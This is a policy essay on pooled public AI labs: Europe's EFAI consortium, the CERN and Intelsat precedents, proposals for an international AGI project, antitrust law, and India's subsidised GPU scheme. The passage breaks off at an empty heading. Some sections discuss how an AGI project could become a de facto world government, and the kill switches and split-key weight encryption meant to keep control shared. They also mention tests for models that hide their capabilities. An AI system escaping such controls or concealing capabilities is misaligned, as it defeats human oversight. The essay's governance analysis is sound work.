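EFAI appears to have grown out of a plan that France and Germany presented at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, notes that the two governments also announced €12 billion in promised private investment that day. By January, 30 leading researchers backed the planned lab, which was due to launch in late March (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*). It launched eight months late, long enough for the world's largest AI data centre to more than double in size on the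 trend that Epoch AI has measured.

### The legal form

EFAI is to become a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a type of organisation the EU created by law in 2022. At least three EU countries have to apply together. The Commission then sets up the consortium by its own decision, so national parliaments don't have to ratify a treaty. The consortium can own property, hire staff and sign contracts in its own name.

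An assembly of members makes the main decisions and appoints a director. Only countries that contribute money or something else of value, such as computing time, can vote. Others can attend as observers, and any EU country can join later on fair terms. Companies and countries outside the EU may become members if the statutes allow it, but the EU countries must together keep a majority of the votes, however much the others pay. The Commission attends without a vote, though it can veto decisions about work that EU programmes fund.

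The seven founding countries have about 270 million residents, or 60 per cent of the EU's population. People in the other twenty EU countries will be able to read the lab's papers, but their governments will have no vote unless they join and contribute.

### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

The planned computing equals about 11,400 chips running all year, at 8,760 GPU-hours each. That is ten times the yearly Swiss computing grant behind Apertus. The world's largest AI site had nearly nine times as many chips in September 2024 and about 67 times as many in May 2026. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the contribution would be worth $200 million to $300 million a year, or about a dollar for each resident of the seven countries.

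The Apertus project gives a rough idea of which models this could train. If its larger first model used nearly all of the 6 million GPU-hours in the final training run, each GPU-hour performed about 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, other models would need the following:

| Model | Operations | GPU-hours | Share of one year's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion weights, trained on as much text as Apertus | 8.1 × 10²³ | 0.8 million | 0.8% |
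| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5.5 million | 6% |
| Apertus (70 billion weights) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 million | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 480 million | 480% |

Training Grok 4 would therefore use almost everything the seven countries plan to provide in five years. Newer chips do several times as much work per hour, but the companies have those chips too.

The lab will also need most of its computing for experiments. If it spent a tenth to a quarter of it on final training runs, as the companies that Denain and Wu studied did, it could train roughly two to four models the size of Kimi K2.5 each year. That would put EFAI on the scale of a good Chinese open-model developer in early 2026, but it would not have the answers from closed models that some Chinese developers have trained on.

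The private funding of €160 million a year (about $185 million) is small by industry standards. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in less than two days.

EFAI's founders hope to avoid competing on scale by working on methods that companies may neglect. They describe its projects as too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for university labs. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists four early priorities: reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results; agents, which carry out tasks on their own; AI for robots; and world models, which predict how a situation will change. A breakthrough in any of these could be worth far more than another large language model. But the big companies also work on all four, so the lab would have to find approaches they have overlooked or given up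 on.

### What made CERN work

Supporters of a pooled European lab often point to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries signed its founding convention in 1953. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its national income, so members do not have to renegotiate contributions every year.

Fixed shares also address free riding, a problem in any shared research project. Suppose a lab costs €140 million a year and its published results are worth €30 million to each of seven countries. If all seven pay, each contributes €20 million and comes out €10 million ahead. A country that leaves still gets the results and saves its €20 million. The remaining six would then pay about €23 million each, and if another left, five would pay €28 million each, still less than the results are worth to them. After a third departure, the last four would each owe €35 million for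 results worth €30 million, and the lab would close. A treaty makes leaving slower and more embarrassing but can't prevent it. Spain, for example, left CERN in 1969 and rejoined in 1983.

Every CERN member sends two delegates to the governing council, one to represent its government and one to represent its scientists. Each country has one vote, regardless of how much it pays. The scientific delegates can tell the council when a politically attractive project makes no sense, and the government delegates can commit money. Under its convention, CERN shall have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. These rules helped countries cooperate in the 1950s, when nuclear physics had obvious military uses.

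Piotr Sankowski, the head of Poland's IDEAS Research Institute, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). An adviser has less power than a CERN delegate, who helps decide the budget. The founders could copy CERN more closely by letting each country send both a scientist and an official to the assembly.

### Where the comparison fails

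A shared AI lab would face more competition from companies than CERN does. An AI researcher can join a company that has far more chips and will probably pay better. A physicist who wants to use a large collider has few other places to go, and no company was racing CERN to build a larger one, since there is no market for Higgs bosons.

Particle physics also changes slowly enough for committees to keep up. CERN's members approved its largest collider in 1994, it started up in 2008, and physicists still use it. Chips bought for EFAI in 2027 will be out of date before the first five years are over. A public lab that takes two years to agree on an upgrade could therefore lose much of the advantage of pooling.

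Open publication is harder too. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, supported the Franco-German plan in its *Frontier AI initiative*. CFG thinks the lab should do security-sensitive research in-house, including work with civilian and military uses, and protect it from espionage. EFAI's founders, by contrast, have committed to open science. They could publish most methods and withhold the weights of dangerous models, but they would need a rule for deciding which models are dangerous. Companies and defence ministries would have reasons to want more secrecy than safety requires.

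CFG had already published a much larger plan, *Building CERN for AI*, in early 2025. It estimates that a lab able to work at the frontier would need €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, or at least €10 billion a year. EFAI's starting funds and planned computing are together worth about €400 million a year, roughly 4% of that annual minimum.

Programme directors at CFG's lab would pay universities and companies to pursue risky ideas, as the American defence research agency DARPA does. In-house teams would handle sensitive work and combine the ideas that succeed. One board of independent experts would check whether the research serves the mission, and another would check whether models are fit to scale up and release, but the member countries would make the final decisions. Members would include EU countries and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Countries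 that joined later might receive less access to sensitive technology.

The plan shares benefits unevenly by design. Members would get control and the best access, and companies could license the technology. Licence fees and income from renting out spare chips would help fund the lab. EFAI's open science gives outsiders more, but it loses most of this income, so the lab depends more on its backers.

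Money on the scale of CFG's plan would be very hard to raise. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres, worth €30 billion in total. Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) reported that just under €10 billion in subsidies was available. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion had been committed, and that the chips would still be American. CFG replies that money matters less than it seems, because DeepSeek made rapid progress with relatively few resources. That is a fair point, but it supports EFAI better than it supports CFG's own €30 billion plan.

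### Countries want something back

A finance minister who pays for a shared lab will want jobs, contracts or start-ups at home. The European Space Agency openly accepts this in its rule of *juste retour* ("fair return"), under which it places contracts in each country roughly in proportion to that country's contribution. This keeps members paying, but it can mean choosing a second-best supplier because of the country it's based in.

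CERN had the same trouble in the late 1960s, when its members argued for years about which country should host the next large accelerator. John Adams, who led the project, ended the dispute in 1970 by proposing to build it next to the existing lab, which was also cheaper.

Dividing resources evenly would be particularly damaging for AI. If each of the seven countries hosted an equal share of EFAI's computing, each site would have about 1,600 chips. The final training run for Apertus took about two months, but it would take five months at one of these sites. The lab could train a model across several sites at once, but the slow connections between them would limit which methods it could use.

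The public computing will come from existing national machines, so some of this division is unavoidable. Scientists in each country will also want to use their country's supercomputers for other research, as the Apertus team discovered. CFG suggests that teams of mixed nationality help decide where resources go. It also wants the lab to avoid deciding by consensus, since one government could then stop chips or staff from moving to another country.

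However, EFAI can't ignore national returns. When research is open, a country gets the published results whether or not it pays, so much of the return on its contribution comes from the engineers who settle nearby and the companies they start. A sensible compromise would be to do the main training work on one or two machines and spread activities that work nearly as well at a distance across the member countries, such as PhD places, smaller research groups and support for start-ups.

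Governments also keep funding similar work separately. In May 2026 Germany's innovation agency SPRIND launched a €125 million programme to create frontier AI labs in Europe. SPRIND's head of challenges, Jano Costard, said that competition was moving too fast to wait for others (TechCentral.ie, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026). The European Commission announced its own contest, to fund a single project that will train a frontier model, in *Turning strategy into action* (2026). Several attempts may be wise when nobody knows which approach will work, but they compete for the same researchers and supercomputers. EFAI's founders justify the lab by saying that no single country or company can assemble enough of either.

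### What OpenEuroLLM has delivered

Europe already has a consortium that builds language models. OpenEuroLLM started in February 2025 to build open models in Europe's languages for companies and public services. It had a budget of €37.4 million, a little over half of it from the EU. Its launch announcement, *Open LLMs for transparent AI in Europe*, lists 20 research institutions, companies and supercomputing centres. Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague coordinates the consortium, and its co-leader was Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI, a Finnish lab that AMD bought in 2024.

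The consortium works at a small scale. Its Prelude 9B has 9 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many. A school or a small company can run Prelude 9B on a good gaming graphics card, which makes it useful for public services in languages that commercial developers neglect.

The Swiss Apertus team, which had started before OpenEuroLLM, released a model nearly eight times the size of Prelude 9B seven months after OpenEuroLLM began. Size is a poor measure of quality, but the Swiss project still suggests that a few institutions with a large computer can do as much as a consortium of twenty.

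OpenEuroLLM's small budget explains part of this. Split evenly, it comes to less than €1.9 million per member over three years. Each member also has to coordinate with nineteen others. EFAI will have about 27 times OpenEuroLLM's total budget over five years and plans to put its researchers in a dedicated lab. It should avoid some of OpenEuroLLM's difficulties if its seven member countries accept a shared lab and don't each insist on their own.

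### Companies that pay for the lab

Private partners are providing about 80 per cent of EFAI's starting funds. If the public computing arrives and is worth $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, the private share of the total falls to between 35 and 43 per cent. The governments' influence therefore depends partly on delivering computing that they have only said they plan to provide. Keeping most of the votes would protect the countries in the assembly, but a company can still influence the lab by hinting that it may not renew its support.

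AMD has a commercial interest in what the lab does. *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer* (Lilly, 2026) reports that the company won a $450 million contract to supply LUMI-AI, a public supercomputer due to open in Finland in 2027. That contract is worth about half of what EFAI's private partners have pledged in total. If EFAI's researchers use AMD chips, they will write software that makes those chips more attractive to other customers. This could benefit the public by giving Nvidia more competition, but the lab should be free to choose Nvidia's chips when they suit an experiment better.

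Schwarz Digits is competing for the gigafactory subsidies, according to Rhein-Zeitung. If the governments provide less computing than planned, the lab might have to rent chips from a company that helps fund it. An open tender would reduce the risk of overpaying.

The companies' support also makes possible some projects that governments would probably not pay for alone. The Commission has tried to limit the conflict of interest in RAISE, a scheme through which companies such as Nvidia and Google DeepMind contribute to AI for science. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) reports that contributors must show sustained support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. EFAI could adopt a similar condition and bar its backers from voting on whether it buys from them.

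### Who profits from open results

Anyone can use open research, but those with the most chips can use it fastest. The world's largest AI site could do in about 11 hours what EFAI's 11,400 chips do in a month. If the lab published a better way to train agents, an American company could test it the same day and sell a product based on it within months.

This has happened before. CERN gave away the software for the World Wide Web in 1993, and American companies made most of the fortunes that came from the Web. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build GPT.

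Whether this is a failure depends on which benefit the public wants. The Web became useful to billions of people partly because CERN charged nobody for it, and Europeans would likewise gain something from EFAI's research if it improved the American chatbots they use. But Europe would still depend on foreign suppliers, whose shareholders would receive most of the income.

EFAI aims to help researchers start European companies. CFG reports that the original plan was to hand over successful projects once "private capital can take over". The companies' investors would then receive the profits from research that a nonprofit and public supercomputers had made possible. Foreign buyers might also acquire the companies, as AMD acquired Silo AI.

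The lab could keep part of the gain by taking a small stake in each start-up that uses its work. Stanford University accepted shares when it licensed Google's original search method, and later sold them for $336 million. If a start-up sold for €10 billion, a 5 per cent stake would earn EFAI up to €500 million, more than three years of its private funding. Most stakes would earn nothing, so the lab couldn't plan its budget around this income. But taking stakes would cost taxpayers little, and investors would probably accept one of that size.

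### The case for working on safety instead

A budget too small to develop frontier models could still pay for a lot of testing of whether other developers' models are safe. Britain set up the forerunner of its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million, less than EFAI's private partners have pledged per year. CFG considers the institute's early leadership a partial template for EFAI.

Safety research is also better suited to open publication. If EFAI invents a reliable test for whether a model is hiding what it can do, the public benefits when richer rivals adopt it. Companies have less reason to fund such tests themselves, because a bad result could delay a product.

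CFG tries to combine the two aims by asking the lab to invent models that are more reliable and easier to understand. It argues that such models would also have a commercial advantage, citing a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which organisations that considered AI's results reliable were 24 per cent more likely to adopt it. The survey is weak support, since organisations may trust AI because they already use it. The broader argument is sound for hospitals and public offices, which often can't use a system whose mistakes they can't explain.

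Governments also have reason to want a lab that builds models because their citizens lost access to Anthropic models in June 2026, and better safety tests would not have restored it. EFAI would train people who could work on a substitute, but it would not have restored access quickly either, since its planned computing is too small to replace a frontier model.

The lab could study a frontier model without building one. Kimi K3's weights are public, and 11,400 H200 chips could run 570 copies of it at once. Researchers who want to know how training produces a fault would need to train models themselves. Training a model like Apertus would take about 6 per cent of the chips' computing capacity for a year.

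## An international AGI project on the model of Intelsat

The seven EFAI countries plan too little computing capacity to train a frontier model, but a coalition that included the United States could afford one. Several researchers have designed such a coalition. The most detailed plan copies Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite network. Intelsat's member countries invested in the network, shared the returns and voted roughly in proportion to how much they used it.

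### How Intelsat worked

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how Intelsat began. In 1961 the United States was losing the space race to the Soviet Union but led in communications satellites, and President Kennedy promised a global satellite system in the same speech in which he promised a moon landing. The US government wanted to win over developing countries and to preempt a network planned by the telephone company AT&T. AT&T's design needed expensive ground stations, and the company had little reason to serve poor countries because most international calls ran between the United States and Europe.

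Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, in 1962 to work with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat, with COMSAT as its manager. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Intelsat's members contributed capital and paid for the capacity they used. They received a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data. Companies from member countries could win contracts in proportion to their country's investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive. This rule was stricter than the European Space Agency's *juste retour*.

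Each country's share of the votes was based on its expected use of the system. The United States began with about 60 per cent, and the agreement guaranteed it a majority however many countries joined later. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed 12.5 per cent of the votes from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over a budget, contract or launch, the United States needed only 8.5 per cent from other members, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

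The United States kept developing countries out of the negotiations that founded Intelsat because it expected them to demand one vote per country. Many joined later and got a useful service, though they had little say. Intelsat's satellites stayed above a fixed point on the Earth, so ground stations could be simpler, and Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones. When competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid the lower prices too.

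American control did not last. The Europeans had accepted it in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate, which both sides expected to do once Europe's technology had improved. The new agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40 per cent and ending COMSAT's management by 1979. Rival satellites and then fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's business, and after the Cold War the United States cared less about impressing developing countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. It had spread the use of satellites for more than thirty years, but it remained an intergovernmental organization only while its richest members wanted it to.

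### Forethought's plan for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Other countries and companies worth more than $1 trillion could buy in later. The project would hire one or more existing developers, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt.

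The shares, or equity, would be divided like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Reserved for countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| For sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Countries only |

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations unless the project approved. This limit is about 160 times the computing used to train the larger Apertus model, and twice what EFAI could do with all five years of its planned computing. The public and community projects in earlier sections could therefore continue, while the leading companies would have to join the project or stop training models above the limit.

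Two physical safeguards are meant to prevent the United States from taking over the project. Half the data centres would be outside the country, and the leaders of every founding member could shut them all down with a kill switch. The project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that unlocking them would require six of the nine founders. One method, Shamir's secret sharing, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the key is the point where the line crosses an axis and each country holds one other point on the line, any two countries can find the key, but one alone learns nothing about it. A curve that takes six points to determine would require six countries.

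Encryption protects weights in storage, but chips need them in usable form whenever the model runs. With half the computing on American soil, the US government might be able to seize a working copy of the weights. The kill switch would help only if the allies noticed in time and the switch still worked. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version, concedes in a footnote that the United States might plausibly refuse the kill switches. It suggests instead that each founder own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only those.

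### One vote under the rules

Suppose the members have to decide whether to publish a model's weights. This is a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Assume that the eight smaller founders each hold just under 1.9 per cent, and that countries hold all the remaining equity and can vote with it.

The United States and five other founders are enough founders to approve publication, but they have only 61.4 per cent of the votes and need another 5.3 points from elsewhere. All nine founders together have 67 per cent and can publish without any other country's support. Every country except the United States combined has only 48 per cent, so the United States can block any decision and can pass any ordinary one alone.

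The United States could have more power than this. Companies get no votes, and Forethought does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. If they don't, and companies buy the whole 23 per cent, countries would hold the other 77 per cent of the equity. The American 52 per cent would then carry 67.5 per cent of the vote, enough for a two-thirds majority without allies. The same would be true at the start, before anyone had bought the shares on sale. Only the rule about six founders would then restrain the United States. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits that rule, and negotiators should restore it.

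### What non-members would get

A country would be in good standing if it had neither attacked a member nor trained a model above the limit without permission. It could then buy access to some of the project's models, trade in products made with AI and receive part of the reserved 10 per cent. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

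Half of the reserve would be split equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If the project paid out $1 trillion in a year and every country qualified, each would receive about $260 million from the reserve, plus $6 for each resident. A country of 50 million people would get about $560 million, or $11 a person. India would get a little over $6 a person, and Tuvalu, with around 10,000 people, roughly $25,000 a person. The United States, which would have paid for its share, would get about $1,500 a person.

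Poor countries would not need any capital to receive this income, an advantage over buying shares on the market, but they would get very little control. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the governing board, and even India's share of the reserve would be about 0.9 per cent of the equity. Forethought acknowledges that the plan underrepresents most of humanity, but doubts that the United States would accept less influence.

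### Other designs for a joint project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter monopoly. A secure facility, perhaps in Singapore, would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would enforce a moratorium everywhere else by having cloud companies stop large training runs, and later by tracking chips. The paper suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Forethought's. Covenant-72B, the model that volunteers trained over the internet, would fall just under it, but Apertus and Kimi K2.5 each used about six times the limit.

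MAGIC would start with narrow systems for problems such as cancer and share the discoveries with all signatories, which costs little once the discoveries are made. It would move on to general AI only if it could show that its designs were safe, and signatories would then share the profits "equitably". Hausenloy and colleagues give no formula for dividing the profits and no voting rule, and they leave political feasibility aside. They also admit that putting all the research in one place could slow down work on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would halt development everywhere until it can be done safely, so there would be no joint project whose benefits could be shared.

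The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, prefers to merge existing efforts gradually. Companies and countries would work together first on secure chips and data centres, then on safety research, and only after that on more capable models. Companies could build trust without taking a big risk at any one step. One might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its contribution to 3 per cent.

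Brundage's plan would give people the most access to the models. People everywhere would get some access to the best models, freer access to weaker ones, and perhaps weights to download. The technology would be in one place, but he wants power over the project to be spread widely, for example by having randomly chosen citizens make some decisions. He leaves open who would earn money from the results.

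Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, takes the F-35 fighter jet programme as a template. Allies helped pay for the jet and received tiered access, but the United States led the programme and got the greatest military benefit. An AI version would bring together the US government, allied democracies and the leading companies. Allies could use the AI model online, or a licensed operator in each country could hold a copy of the weights under inspection. Belfield notes that the F-35 is also notorious for delays and cost overruns.

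| Design | Who can use the AI | Who gets the income | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Members, with limited access for others in good standing | Shareholders, with 10% reserved for countries in good standing | Countries by equity, with a US majority |
| MAGIC | Signatories, starting with scientific results | Signatories, by a formula not yet written | Signatories, by rules not yet written |
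| Brundage | Everyone, with limits on the strongest models | Left open | Governments, the public and some randomly chosen citizens |
| Belfield | Participating countries | Companies and participating countries | The United States, after consulting allies |

The plans with the most detail on funding and voting also give the United States the most power. Belfield thinks equal votes would risk deadlock, or a vote against the United States that it would not accept. He leaves the question of benefits for poorer countries to future research.

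### Would the United States join?

Forethought argues that the United States would gain a monopoly that it mostly controlled and other countries helped pay for. It expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Since nobody would pay for the reserved 10 per cent, the United States would have to provide $578 billion, about 58 per cent of the money, for 52 per cent of the profits. The other eight founders would owe $167 billion. If they split this equally, New Zealand would owe $21 billion, around 8 per cent of its yearly output.

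Sharing costs is a weak incentive for an international project while investors are willing to pay. Anthropic's spending commitments alone would nearly cover the cost of such a training run. The US government could let private companies pay and still regulate them.

Access to chips is a better reason for the United States to share an AGI project with its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The United States was not this dependent on its allies when it founded Intelsat. Forethought suggests that allies could threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or start a rival project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", so that other countries do not have to depend on the United States and China.

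The allies could not push the United States very hard, though, because, as Belfield points out, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on its military protection. Forethought's plan also does not include Taiwan as a founder, in order to make China more likely to join, so the group that is supposed to restrain the United States would lack the ally with the most valuable factories.

Forethought thinks American leaders would be much more interested in an international project if they expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI. It thinks they are more likely to see AI as a very important but ordinary technology, like electricity. Chatham House, a London think tank, says the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it wants to. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that a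 new lab that tries to catch up with the companies is politically realistic but would do little for safety, while a merger of all the companies would help but is unrealistic. The essay recommends a treaty that bans the most dangerous developments, followed by an inspection agency.

### Antitrust law

Companies that want to cooperate before any treaty exists risk antitrust lawsuits. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. Leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The subscribers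 argue that customers get less for their money if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly.

The suit is only an accusation, and public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding deal. But the suit shows the legal risk in Brundage's plan, in which competitors would share computing, research secrets and eventually a timetable. He expected governments would have to give special permission, because antitrust law has no exception for safety. Amodei also asked for a narrow waiver, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said the work did not need to wait for one.

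The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for an exemption. Congress could therefore remove much of the problem by passing a law that authorises a joint project. There is a precedent from 1961, when the Justice Department exempted Lockheed and other companies so that they could work on a joint satellite system. Political support is harder to win today. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for the AI companies.

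### Negotiating while the technology moves

Forethought presents Intelsat as proof that countries can reach an agreement quickly. The founders signed two years after Congress passed the satellite law. There were only a few of them, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone put off the hardest questions by making the agreement temporary. Forethought's AGI treaty would also be temporary, lasting until five years after AGI or 2045, whichever came first.

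Even two years of negotiation is a long time in AI. At the rate Epoch AI has measured, the largest AI data centre would become about eleven times as large in that time. The permanent Intelsat agreements took four years from the first conference to entry into force. Drafting a treaty before there is political support for it could save time, which is the main reason Forethought gives for publishing such a specific proposal, though it expects many of the details to be wrong.

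### China and the risk of a race

The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and started its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Intersputnik remained small because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China is a much stronger rival in AI, as the success of its open models shows.

Forethought proposes inviting China to join, but not as a founder. If China bought all the equity on sale, it would hold about 24 per cent, including its part of the reserve, which is too little to block a major decision on its own. In return, it would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. A Chinese government that feared American power would have little reason to accept, and the threat of losing AI trade would give it another reason to make its own chips. The plan could well start the race it is meant to prevent, particularly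 if the project began by training models ten times larger than anyone else's.

Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage. He hopes to reassure it with inspections and shared safety results, and argues that a coalition would find it harder than a single government to plan a surprise attack in secret. Brundage wants China to join eventually and thinks the question must be settled fairly soon. MAGIC needs China from early on, since a worldwide moratorium without it would be meaningless. But Chatham House reports that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its model weights and training methods.

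A smaller agreement might be easier to reach. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing AI talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to check compliance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the US government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Such an agreement would lower the risk of a race but would not give anyone a share of the income.

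### One project or several

The main argument for a monopoly is that a project without close rivals could pause for safety work, as could the single AGI company that Bostrom considers. Forethought thinks even pauses of a few months could be hugely valuable when AI starts to improve itself. A single project would also be easier to guard against theft.

A monopoly would be hard to maintain, however. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, then in five years a training run the size of Apertus's could match one that takes 10²⁷ operations today. The project would have to keep lowering the limit, which both Forethought and Hausenloy and colleagues allow for. Eventually it would have to forbid the university and community models that the original limit allowed, or accept that others could build what it had tried to control.

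The greater danger is that an AGI monopoly succeeds. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue that if AGI quickly led to far more capable systems, the first project to build it could become a world government in practice. It might automate most of the economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from catching up. They think this possibility is a reason to prefer a project run by a coalition of democracies to one run by a company or a single state.

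They illustrate the point with a simple model in which the leader of a democracy has a 20 per cent chance of trying to turn the project into an autocracy. If four leaders had to conspire to succeed, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This assumes that the four leaders' ambitions are independent, but authoritarian movements often spread between countries. Suppose instead that each leader is 80 per cent likely to have such aims in 10 per cent of periods, and about 13 per cent likely in the rest. The average is still 20 per cent, but the chance that all four conspire rises to about 4 per cent, some 26 times as high. One commenter on the note similarly worried that political factions reach across borders and could capture several democracies at once.

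Under Forethought's voting rules, the United States can make ordinary decisions alone. The protection of needing four leaders applies only to major decisions, and only if negotiators keep the requirement for six founders.

Belfield accepts that a joint project would concentrate power further, from perhaps four frontier developers to one. He answers that rising costs are already concentrating it, and that several elected governments are more accountable than a company or a single state. Forethought has become less sure of its plan. Its author now expects a milder intelligence explosion and thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly, because a pause is less necessary if progress is slower and companies have their own reasons to be careful.

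### Promises to countries outside

Before AGI exists, countries outside the project can offer its members an agreement not to build a rival, and some can also offer minerals, energy or engineers. Once the members have AGI, they may need none of this. If so, a promise made in 2027 to share profits in 2035 would depend on the members' goodwill.

The draft treaty makes this promise easy to break. Amending the treaty takes two-thirds of the votes, and the nine founders have 67 per cent, so they could abolish the 10 per cent reserve without the consent of any country that benefits from it. They could also vote that a particular country was no longer in good standing. If the United States alone wanted to stop paying, Congress could override the treaty with a later law, as Bostrom warns.

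Intelsat's history is only partly reassuring. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate and gave up its majority. But it had expected its technological lead to shrink, so it most wanted control in the early years. Forethought recognises that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to give up control later. The allies could also bargain in 1969 because Intelsat needed their traffic and ground stations, whereas an AGI project might need very little from other countries.

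Negotiators could strengthen the promises by requiring a majority of non-founding countries to approve any change to the reserve. They could also have the project pay in advance, for example by putting part of each year's investment into a fund that poorer countries control. If 1 per cent of a $1 trillion project went into such a fund, the fund would receive $10 billion, a little over $1 for each person in the world. That is far less than the reserve might eventually pay, but the founders could not take it back by changing the treaty. Published model weights would be just as hard to take back, but they would carry the risks of any open release.

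## India's subsidised computing: access for those without a frontier lab

Countries outside an international project can still help their own people build AI. India pays part of the cost when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent AI chips. This subsidy is the largest part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹103.7 billion (about $1.15 billion at ₹90 to the dollar).

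### How the subsidy works

The government leaves most of the buying to cloud companies. They bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets the rate. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, approves users and pays part of their bill. According to PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a briefing from the government's press office, companies were offering more than 38,000 GPUs by February 2026, compared with an original target of 10,000, at ₹65 (72 cents) an hour.

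The ₹65 is an average that includes chips too weak to train a large model. An hour on Nvidia's H100 costs users ₹92 ($1.02), according to a minister's reply in Morung Express' *IndiaAI Mission*. The price list in PIB's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025) shows a lowest bid of ₹153 ($1.70), which a 40 per cent subsidy reduces to ₹92. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* puts the world market rate at $2.50 to $3. The bidding therefore takes about a dollar off the market price, and the subsidy another 68 cents.

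Here is what a training run the size of the first Apertus would cost at each price:

| Price per GPU-hour | Final run (6 million GPU-hours) | With experiments (10 million) |
|---|---|---|
| World market, $2.50 to $3 | $15–18 million | $25–30 million |
| Indian bid price, $1.70 | $10.2 million | $17 million |
| After the subsidy, $1.02 | $6.1 million | $10.2 million |

Few start-ups or universities have $6 million for one training run. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government may cover the whole cost for companies building foundation models, which others can adapt to many purposes. But the first award to Sarvam, a start-up building large language models, covered only 40 per cent of its bill of about $27 million.

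*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, sets out who may apply. Start-ups need official recognition and experience with AI. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning five papers with at least five citations each, or a similar record. Small businesses and government bodies also qualify. IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours a month, while a committee reviews larger ones. With 5,000 GPU-hours, a team can run eight chips for 26 days, which is enough to adapt a small model but not to train a large one.

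### Who received the computing

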